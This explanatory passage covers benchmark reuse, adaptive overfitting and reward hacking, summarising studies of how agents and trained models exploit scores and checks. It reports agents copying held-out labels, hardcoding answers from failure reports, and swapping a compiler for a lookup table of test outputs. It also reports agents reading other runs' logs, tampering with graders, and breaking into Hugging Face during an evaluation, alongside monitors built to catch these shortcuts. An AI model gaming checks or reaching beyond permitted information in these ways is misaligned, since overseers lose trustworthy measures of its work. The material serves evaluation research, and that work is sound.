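Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, but systematic studies have found much less score inflation than the theory suggests. The earlier 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of the problem, but that evidence was less systematic.

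In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models stayed the same, and improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. If those improvements had come from fitting the old images, they should have disappeared on the new ones, so the researchers attributed most of the fall to differences between the old and new images.

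In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 models with different settings, such as the learning rate, then picked the best model twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the result on every benchmark, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. In 41% to 48% of runs on the two image tasks, choosing by test score gave no advantage, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. The ranking of the models barely changed.

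These results are reassuring for a modest search. However, the settings were chosen at random, not in response to earlier scores, so the experiment mostly measures the slow growth expected for queries fixed in advance. It is weaker evidence about what happens when someone studies each score before choosing the next model.

Reused benchmarks may remain reliable because successful models give very similar answers, so a thousand of them behave like far fewer independent attempts. The 400 random lists were dangerous partly because they were independent of one another. Another possible reason is that good methods are simple to describe, so they can contain little detail about the test items.

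### Compressing an agent's discoveries

Bertran and colleagues tested the second explanation with research agents, which suit this test better than human researchers because a fresh agent remembers nothing of earlier runs. An agent called the explorer, based on Claude Opus, repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on a validation set. The team kept a separate holdout that the explorer never saw. The eight datasets covered census data, synthetic gene data, film-review sentiment, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

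In the first experiment, the explorer received ordinary numerical scores for up to several hundred attempts. Each time it reached a new best score, another agent compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, then had to train a model from that prompt and the training data, without the validation set or the explorer's code. One prompt for CIFAR-10 specified the network type, layer sizes and a few training settings.

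The explorer's scores on the validation set and the holdout stayed close throughout, so ordinary use had produced little overfitting. With either prompt length, the reproducer's score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three exceptions were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

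For such prompts, the experiment is stronger evidence than the formal bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points, because it covers every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

In the second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. It did as well as or slightly better than the explorer that saw numerical scores on all eight datasets, with three runs on each. On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the one-bit bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout were 0.0 to 1.9 points. Developers might therefore lose little by hiding exact scores, at least on tasks where good ideas produce clear improvements.

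The researchers then tried to cause overfitting. They told the explorer to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and let it read the validation items and their answers. For several datasets, they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. The agents had mostly trained their models on the validation data.

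A reproducer with a 128-token prompt fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of those checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce was therefore a good sign of overfitting, but the overfitting here was extreme. An agent that trains on thousands of answers can't fit them into a 128-token prompt. Gains of 1 or 2 points from ordinary repeated scoring would often fall within the 5% tolerance, so this experiment doesn't show whether the method could detect them.

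### Agent tasks with few items and detailed feedback

The eight datasets had at least 5,000 validation items in the main experiments, whereas agent benchmarks often have 100 to 500 tasks. With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the one-bit bound gives these margins:

| Test items | One score on fresh items | First improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 17 points | 33 points |
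| 500 | 6 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

These are worst-case limits, and the actual error is usually smaller. But with 100 tasks, the limits can't guarantee that a 10-point gain is real, even under the strictest feedback.

Coding agents and their developers also receive much more than one bit. An error message can name the failing function, show the input and print the expected result. A 100-token message has so many possible forms that the bound exceeds 100 points on a 500-task benchmark. Most of those forms would never occur, but the bound can no longer rule out serious overfitting.

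When a benchmark has few tasks, a short description can also contain a lot of information about the test. Suppose a developer reads the log of a failed task and adds a line to the agent's instructions saying that one supplier writes dates in American order. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, fixing that failure adds one percentage point, and ten such lines could add ten. A reproducer given the same lines would get the same score, so the compression test would not detect the problem. With 5,000 tasks, each line would add only 0.02 points.

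*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied programs that language models improve by repeated search against a benchmark, and found that leading models write code specific to the benchmark even when nobody asks them to cheat. It tested for this by running the finished programs on fresh configurations.

The results from Bertran and colleagues apply best to a large private set of tasks that returns only a score or a yes/no reply. Agents still need error messages to fix their mistakes, but those can come from separate development tasks. If the developer also reads the logs from the private tasks, those become development tasks too, and she needs new ones for an independent score.

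## What happens when people and agents develop against a score

In everyday development, an adaptive query is usually a small engineering task. The program around an agent's model, often called a harness, contains the instructions, the tools and the rules for retrying. Developers can change it many times a day while the model's weights stay fixed, so test scores can shape the agent even though nobody trains the model on them.

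### How a score gets into the work

Suppose the developer of the expense agent has 100 test tasks. The score can influence her work in four ways:

- She submits several finished versions and releases the one with the highest score.
- She edits the instructions or tools, and keeps each edit that raises the score.
- She reads the failure messages and fixes the cases they describe.
- She hands the job to another agent, which edits the code, runs the scoring program, keeps what helps and starts again without supervision.

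*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) counts the evaluator as a component of the system, because a reported gain depends on how closely the score follows the true quality of the work.

How fast information leaks depends on the reply to each submission. The table ranks replies by how much they can reveal, in bits where possible. One bit is the answer to one yes/no question.

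| Reply | Most that one reply can reveal about 100 tasks | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt | Nothing about quality | Confirm that the submission arrived |
| Whether it beat the best so far | 1 bit | Keep or drop a change |
| The number of tasks passed | 6.7 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 101) | Compare versions |
| Pass or fail for each task | 100 bits | Concentrate on the failed tasks |
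| The failed inputs and the agent's outputs | The content of the failed tasks | Find the fault, or write a rule for that one case |
| The same, with the expected answers | The answers to the failed tasks | Copy the answers into the program |

Agents have inferred hidden labels from differences between exact scores, which the Ladder and similar rules make harder.

An agent can still make progress when it gets only receipts, not scores. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran agents on Kaggle machine-learning competitions without returning test scores. The agents had to judge their own versions on training examples they had set aside. In the study's second benchmark, NatureBench, an agent could request its score as often as it liked. A task counted as a success if the best score from the whole run beat the published result by a set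 margin, so the same score guided the agent and determined its final result.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies had privately tested many variants there before publishing a result. Meta had tested 27 before its Llama 4 release.

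If 27 variants were equally good and the errors in their ratings were independent, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high on average. A company that tested only one variant would not get this advantage.

The platform replied that it tried to honour every company's requests for tests, and that one company's choice to submit more didn't mean others were treated unfairly. It also objected that the paper's simulation was flawed. Real variants do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. But equal access still lets every company inflate its score in the same way. Rating the chosen variant only on new votes would remove the inflation.

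### Agents that can read the answers

An agent can get a high score with much less work if the answers are in its workspace. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a user looks only at the score and keeps asking for a better one.

In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program to classify people in census data. They had labels for 600 training examples and 200 public test examples, while the researchers kept another 200 examples private. After each round, the user reported the public score and asked the model to improve it. All ten runs reached 100% on the public examples within ten rounds, but accuracy on the private examples stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first exploited the public labels after 1.4 rounds on average, and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

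The main experiment used 34 tasks based on Kaggle competitions, with tabular, text or image data. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, which gave 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. A run counted as exploitative if the agent used the public labels as a shortcut in at least one round. This happened in 403 runs (30%), on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents.

The paper's conclusion gives 462 exploitative runs instead of 403, but 403 fits the reported rates better. Those rates imply about 388 exploitative runs for the GPT and Claude models, and the other four models rarely exploited. The true number may be somewhat higher because the model judge that did the labelling missed some exploits. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92% of 214 sampled rounds, and 15 of its 17 errors were missed exploits.

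More capable agents exploited the score more often. After five rounds, the rank correlation between an agent's private performance and its exploitation rate was 0.77. GPT-5.4 exploited the score in 97% of its runs. However, the thirteen agents came from only four model families, and the weak ones included three older Llama models, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between families.

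These results mainly show agents using the answers directly, not the gradual statistical leakage that comes from repeated scoring. In 53% of the exploitative rounds, the agent copied the labels, which it could have done without ever receiving a score. In 47%, it trained a model on them. Only 10% involved tuning settings on the public examples, which is closer to ordinary overfitting. Some rounds fit more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

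The user's tone affected how soon this happened. The researchers ran four strong agents once on each of three tasks at four levels of pressure:

| User's tone | Runs that exploited by round 5 | Mean round of first exploit | Private performance (rank from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 3 of 12 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| Insistent (the default) | 9 of 12 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
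| Insulting | 5 of 12 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

The difference between 3 and 9 runs is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04), but the drop from 9 to 5 could easily be. The default setting already involved heavy pressure, so the 30% rate may not apply to users who ask politely.

An explicit prohibition had a larger effect. With the default instructions, all 12 runs in this comparison exploited the labels. Describing the labels as part of a held-out test reduced this to 9, and forbidding their use for training, tuning, calibration or prediction reduced it to 1. In one run with the milder wording, Opus 4.6 reread the instruction, decided not to train on the labels, and then copied them into its submission. Many of these agents may have treated the labels as permitted unless told otherwise. A prohibition is easy to add and worth including, but keeping the labels out of the workspace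 doesn't rely on the agent's compliance.

### An unattended loop with and without a held-out test

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave agents a problem from a real application for practising Quran recitation from memory. The program receives an error-prone speech transcript, identifies the verses and splits the text by verse. It should also reject recordings that contain no recitation. The researchers had 258 recordings with correct answers.

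Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts. They started from an almost empty program with an error of 2.0 and had an hour or 30 experiments, whichever came first. In each experiment, the agent changed the program, ran the scoring script, which it couldn't edit, and kept the change if the error fell.

In the first study, the agents developed and scored their programs on the same recordings. Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code. All six programs used much the same general method, and Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex then extended its lead largely by adding special cases. One program mapped a single garbled transcript directly to the right verse. The Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers each, while the Claude programs contained none. Codex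 could copy the expected verses from the failure reports.

For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings for a final test, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the final test, and isolated each run from the others. The memorised verse numbers disappeared from the Codex programs. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the study can't show which of them mattered. Removing the answers may have been enough, since it left the agents much less to copy.

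Codex's results were still much better on the recordings it could develop against, and in two of its runs the error was about ten times higher on the final test than on the training recordings. But on identifying and splitting verses, its held-out error was 0.085, lower than Claude Code's 0.121, so an agent with a larger gap between training and held-out error can still produce the better program. The extra tuning neither visibly helped nor hurt Codex's results on new recordings.

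The combined error is less informative because only two of the held-out recordings contained no recitation, so failing to reject one of them added 0.5 to the error. One Codex run made this mistake, which raised the Codex average to 0.251 and put Codex behind Claude Code.

The same quirk affects the study's most striking claim, that the best agent-written program was about ten times better than the application's hand-built one. The agent-written program's error was 0.079 and the hand-built program's was 0.760, but 0.5 of that 0.760 came from one recording that the hand-built program failed to reject. On identifying and splitting verses, the agent-written program's error was about a third of the hand-built one's. The team acknowledges that it also used the held-out results to choose which program to deploy, so those recordings no longer provide an independent score for the deployed program.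 The three Codex programs had similar held-out errors on the main task, so this choice probably inflated the result only a little.

### Information from outside the permitted feedback

During the same project, agents found information that the researchers hadn't meant to provide. One Codex run used the shared version history to read logs from the first study and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its own long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts, then gave each new run a copy of the project with no earlier history or test data.

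In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's August 2026 account, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them rather than to steal its answers.

### Separate sets for searching, selecting and final scoring

Developers can reduce the effects of repeated scoring by using three sets of test material. Scores on the search set guide changes. Developers then use a selection set, which nobody consults during the search, to choose among the best candidates, and a final set to score the chosen version once.

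If all 200 complaint-sorting models are really 90% accurate, their errors are independent, and each set has 1,000 complaints, the best score on the search set will average about 92.6%. The developer then scores the ten best models on the selection set. The top score there will average about 91.5%, because she is still picking the highest score, but from fewer models. That model's score on the final set will average 90%. If she changes the model because she dislikes that score, the final set becomes part of the search.

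In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built this separation into a system in which eight agents work on Kaggle competitions and improve on one another's solutions. The researchers divide the labelled data once, giving the agents 80% to read and reserving 10% as the search set and 10% as the selection set. A program outside the agents' control scores each solution, and the agents see only the search score. The competition's test data serve as the final set.

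Without this arrangement, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. On average, they ranked at the 57th percentile among human competitors after 24 hours and the 56th after 72 hours. Earlier research had found the same stagnation or decline in long searches and attributed it to overfitting. With the arrangement, the agents ranked at the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

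Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to noise. An agent that picks a new validation split each time will sometimes get an easy one, which makes a mediocre solution look like the best so far. In one failure, a bug in the evaluation code produced perfect scores whatever the data, which ruined the rest of the search. To test for memorisation, they compared solutions chosen by the search score with those chosen by the selection score. The two differed only marginally in final performance, and solutions chosen by the search score kept improving with time, whereas overfitting to the search set should have made them worse.

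This is good evidence that a fixed, hidden search set can remain reliable throughout a long search, and it agrees with the small gaps that Bertran and colleagues found in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about the earlier systems. The comparison used only hidden labels, whereas agents that choose their own validation data can also read its answers. The full arrangement also changed several things at once, and the small difference between the two ways of choosing suggests that the separate selection set contributed little to the gain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

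Brilliantov and colleagues tested a hidden validation set in a different setting and got an inconclusive result. The model GLM 5.2 made independent attempts at 29 Kaggle tasks within 12 hours per task, and the harness submitted the attempt with the best validation score. They compared its percentile with that of the best attempt available, which only the test labels could identify:

| Change to the procedure | Attempt chosen | Best attempt available | Gap (95% interval) |
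|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Stricter validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| A shared baseline program to start from | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |
| A hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |

The interval for the hidden set overlaps heavily with the interval for no change, and the researchers draw no strong conclusions. Hiding the validation data also left less data for training, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. The shared baseline had the smallest gap, but mainly because the best available attempt was worse. The attempts the harness chose with that baseline were no better, so a small gap is a poor goal on its own.

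Their tentative explanation also involves inconsistent measurement. Each independent attempt designs its own validation split, so the harness compares scores that aren't on the same scale. In a separate 24-hour test, the gap was 1.9 points for one long session, which could keep using the same validation procedure, and 6.8 points for independent attempts.

The hidden sets may have produced different results because the scores were used differently. In *AIRA2*, a misleading score affects every later solution built on the wrong candidate. In the test by Brilliantov and colleagues, the attempts were independent, so a misleading score could affect only the final choice.

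### What access to the score is worth

Scores help agents find and keep better work, so withholding them has a downside. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents perform without scores. In their method, an agent makes six attempts at a task over three rounds. A second agent inspects the resulting files or application data, and its findings can change both agents' instructions for the next round. Neither agent receives a benchmark score.

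In one marketing task, both initial attempts failed to read a spreadsheet of contacts and sent no emails. The inspecting agent found another way to open the spreadsheet, that step was added to the working agent's instructions, and a later attempt passed. The inspecting agent can also be wrong. In a finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for the report's date, and the method replaced a correct output with an incorrect one.

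The researchers compared their method with an existing one, the Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM), which changes only the working agent's procedures. They ran HGM both with and without benchmark scores:

| Tasks | HGM without scores | Verify by Doing, without scores | HGM with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.8% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Customer service at a bank | 41.2% | 49.5% | 56.4% |
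| Professional documents (GDPval), rubric score | 78.0% | 82.4% | 83.6% |

On the office tasks, the best method without scores was 5.6 percentage points behind the one with scores. Because those are different methods, the two HGM columns give a cleaner estimate of the effect of access to scores, at 10.8 points. Better inspection made up about half of that difference. Some of its benefit came from better choices among finished attempts. Given the same six attempts, the improved version of the inspecting agent picked a passing one on 35.8% of tasks, compared with 31.2% for the initial version.

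The 42.6% has a different meaning from the 37.0%. In the HGM runs with scores, the benchmark's own scores guided the changes and the choice of output, and then the same benchmark graded that output on the same task. At least three things could have raised the result:

- The agent learned a better procedure that would also help on other tasks.
- Its procedure stayed the same, and the score identified an attempt that happened to succeed.
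- It engaged in reward hacking.

All three count equally toward the final score. The second can be large on its own. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on every attempt, and a perfect check selects from six independent attempts. The agent will submit correct work on 74% of tasks (1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>), but its next attempt without the check will still have a 20% chance of success. The gain in submitted work is useful wherever the check is available, but the agent itself hasn't improved.

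Testing the agent on new tasks without access to the score would show whether it had learned a better procedure. That test wasn't possible here, because both methods reset the agent's instructions after each task. An evaluator could instead use some of each task's requirements for feedback and keep the others for the final score. This would be feasible in AutomationBench, which already checks several requirements per task. This split would reveal whether an agent had tailored its work to the visible requirements, unless the hidden ones were so similar that the same trick satisfied both.

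## What happens when a check becomes the training reward

When agents use a score to improve their work while their model's weights stay fixed, any gains stay in a program or a set of instructions. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, because a training program uses the check's verdict as a reward and adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A weakness in the check can affect everything the model does afterwards.

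### How a verdict changes the weights

One round of training on an agent task has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, such as ten tries at fixing a bug. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A check scores each attempt. Software tests usually give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a rubric gives a fraction.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
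4. The program changes the weights so that actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The updated model then attempts other tasks, and the cycle repeats. In its simplest form, the change to the weights *θ* is proportional to

Σ (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of attempt *i*, *r̄* is the group average, and *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability the model assigns to the actions in that attempt. The symbol ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> stands for the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. GRPO, a common method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

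The formula uses only the score, whether or not the work is right. Suppose that of ten attempts, three right ones and one wrong one pass, and the other six fail. The average is 0.4, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.6, and the false accept gets the same reinforcement as the right work. A false reject makes right work less likely. If all ten attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the round changes nothing.

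A shortcut that starts out rare can still become the most common approach. Suppose it appears in 1% of attempts, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.07 because it passes the check more often than ordinary work. It would account for half of all attempts after about 68 rounds and 90% after about 100. The growth would slow if ordinary work also began to pass more often. A shortcut that the model never tries gets no reinforcement, so the outcome also depends on how easily the model can find one.

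### More passes from the same amount of right work

The first section's example had 30 right runs in 100, and a check that passed 95% of right runs and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose training leaves the number of right runs at 30 but makes wrong runs better at passing:

| Wrong runs that pass | Passes in 100 runs | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.5 | 80% |
| 20% | 42.5 | 67% |
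| 40% | 56.5 | 50% |
| 60% | 70.5 | 40% |

The number of passes nearly doubles, from 35.5 to 70.5, although the agent produces no more correct work than before. The share of passes that are correct falls by about half, so the recipient has less reason to trust each pass.

Real improvement could produce the same number of passes. If the check still passed only 10% of wrong runs, an agent that got 71 of 100 runs right would also pass about 70.5 times, and 96% of those passes would be right. Because both agents have the same pass rate, telling them apart requires measuring the false accept rate again on the trained agent's own work. The rate measured before training no longer applies.

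### The 2022 results on learned rewards

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they treated a large reward model's score as the truth and called it the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the large model's labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy while tracking both scores.

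The proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes a way to repair rubrics before training, cites this decline as a basic result on reward hacking. For reinforcement learning, Gao and his co-authors fitted the gain in gold reward with the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at ln *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, and the gain returns to zero at ln *d* = *α*/*β*. On this curve, a model that moves *e* (about 2.7) times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

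They also tested choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from *n* samples, which doesn't change the model's weights. The curve for this method was *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*), which returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. Selecting answers by an imperfect score can therefore do similar damage without any training.

The formulas show why a rising reward is poor evidence that training should continue. They don't predict where an agent trained on software tests would peak, because they were fitted to one experiment on short answers in which another model served as the "truth".

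### Visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar divergence in coding agents by giving each task two sets of tests. The 30 tasks range from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, but not the held-out tests, which combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both at once.

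A search program repeatedly asked an agent to improve its code. In two of the three search strategies, the program used the visible score to choose which versions to keep or develop. This is the selection part of reinforcement learning, but no model's weights were updated.

In one run, an agent wrote a 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In a later version, the agent replaced the compiler with a 2,900-line lookup table of outputs it had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program chose it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

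Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

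The gap is best read as how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking because the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification. This seems too broad. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't make its parts work together will also have a gap, and weaker models did have larger gaps.

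A program can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones without any cheating. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler using a suite of more than 900 valid C programs as tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled most valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice, because the original suite never tested for errors.

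Showing the agent some tests that combine features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. More tests can help an agent that has the skill but lacks feedback, though they may do little for an agent that can't yet build what the tests require.

### Training against a rubric

When a judge scores answers against a rubric, the score can be wrong because the judge makes mistakes or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, using the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models served as a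 reference panel, and their verdicts were never used in the reward.

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%. During training, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint. They called a new credit incorrect if all three panel members rejected it:

| Training judge | Incorrect new credits, medical | Incorrect new credits, science |
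|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rise could happen even if the model got no better at fooling the judge. If real improvements run out while the judge keeps making mistakes, those mistakes will make up a growing share of the new credits. But quality did fall on a separate test, HealthBench. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

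The judges made the same kinds of error throughout. In about a third of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In another third, the answer only implied what the criterion required. In the rest, the answer covered a related point or just the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

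Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. The panel of three models compared answers to the medical questions from before and after this training. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

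The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking whether claims were true. Adding material was therefore a good way to raise the score, and the trained model's answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights. They also trained only once with each combination of settings, used models instead of people for the comparisons, and studied single answers, not long agent tasks.

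Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit by changing it during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random subset of criteria at each step. This makes it harder for the model to rely on any one loophole, but it can't add missing criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study exploitation under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plant known biases in a judge and look for when the model starts to exploit them.

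### Training with a monitor on coding tasks

The strongest evidence here on agents comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models. The team trained a coding model on tasks made from real pull requests, with test results as the reward. Before training, the team removed later changes from the repositories' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it.

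The model still found shortcuts. In 4.3% of its attempts, it retrieved something that contained the solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. When it tampered with the grading program, only 41% of attempts passed. Removing known leaks seems to have made some shortcuts ineffective, but searching for the solution still helped. These are correlations, so easier tasks could explain part of the difference.

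The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, opened files and network requests. If the record matches a known shortcut, such as opening the original pull request, the training program applies a penalty. Periodically, another agent reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds any it finds to the monitor's list.

The team divided the passes into hacked ones, which triggered the monitor, and clean ones, which didn't. The pass rates below are the sums of the two:

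| Benchmark | Clean passes without and with monitor | Hacked passes without and with monitor | All passes without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

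The model trained without the monitor had the highest pass rate on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at pass rates would have chosen it. But on SWE-bench Verified, more than half of its passes involved a monitored shortcut.

The table's estimate of the improvement is uncertain because the same monitor supplied the training penalty and decided which passes were clean. If the model learned a shortcut missing from the list, passes that used it would count as clean. Some hacked passes may also contain correct patches that the model could have written without help. A monitor not used in training, or a human review of a sample from both groups, would give a better estimate.

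The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving their checks. New shortcuts appeared as training went on, which supports updating the monitor, but the experiment doesn't establish that every fixed check eventually fails. A sound proof checker applied to a correctly stated theorem leaves a model much less to exploit than a few software tests do.

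### When training on a check builds real skill

Reinforcement also makes proper work more common when doing the task properly is the most reliable way to pass the check. A broad, sound check leaves few other ways to pass.

There is good evidence that better checks lead to better models. The Qwen Team used an agent to find coding tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that didn't match the instructions. Training without those tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Many tasks that the model never solved were faulty, so they had used up training attempts without providing a useful reward.

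The team saw a similar effect with web pages. When judges read the code and looked at fixed screenshots, the model learned to write longer code, which raised its score. A judge that used a program to click buttons and fill in forms in a real browser avoided this problem. The team also used this browser-based judge to choose training examples from groups of four attempts, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. That result is useful because the evaluation didn't rely on the judge that chose the examples.

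### How a test can influence training indirectly

A test can shape a model even if its score is never used to update the weights. Developers save copies of the model at different stages of training, called checkpoints, and often use a benchmark to decide which one to keep. Any later training then starts from that checkpoint.

Developers can also use a check to select training data, as the Qwen Team did with web pages. The model then learns to imitate the attempts that passed. With the original check in the calculation above, 20% of the selected examples would be wrong. If 60% of wrong runs passed, more than half of the selected examples would be wrong.

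Published transcripts can also turn a check into training feedback, though more slowly. An evaluator might post full records of agents solving a benchmark for others to inspect. If a developer later collects those pages as training data, the next model learns from worked solutions to the test, including any shortcuts the agents took. Even a small amount of this material may matter. Zhao and colleagues report that in an experiment called Countdown-Code, initial training data with 1% cheating examples led to severe reward hacking once reinforcement learning began.

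### Alignment tests that choose their own fixes

Alignment tests check for unwanted behaviour such as deception or helping with harmful requests. Suppose a developer tries 150 methods to reduce deception and keeps the one with the best score on a deception test. Some of the 150 methods may only change how the model responds to questions that resemble the test, and the developer can't tell from the scores which ones these are.

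Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dealt with this problem by keeping several tests apart. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten alignment failures, one at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each test had a different role:

- Three to five benchmarks guided the search. The agents received scores on these but never saw the test questions.
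- A held-out benchmark, which the agents knew nothing about, chose among the leading methods.
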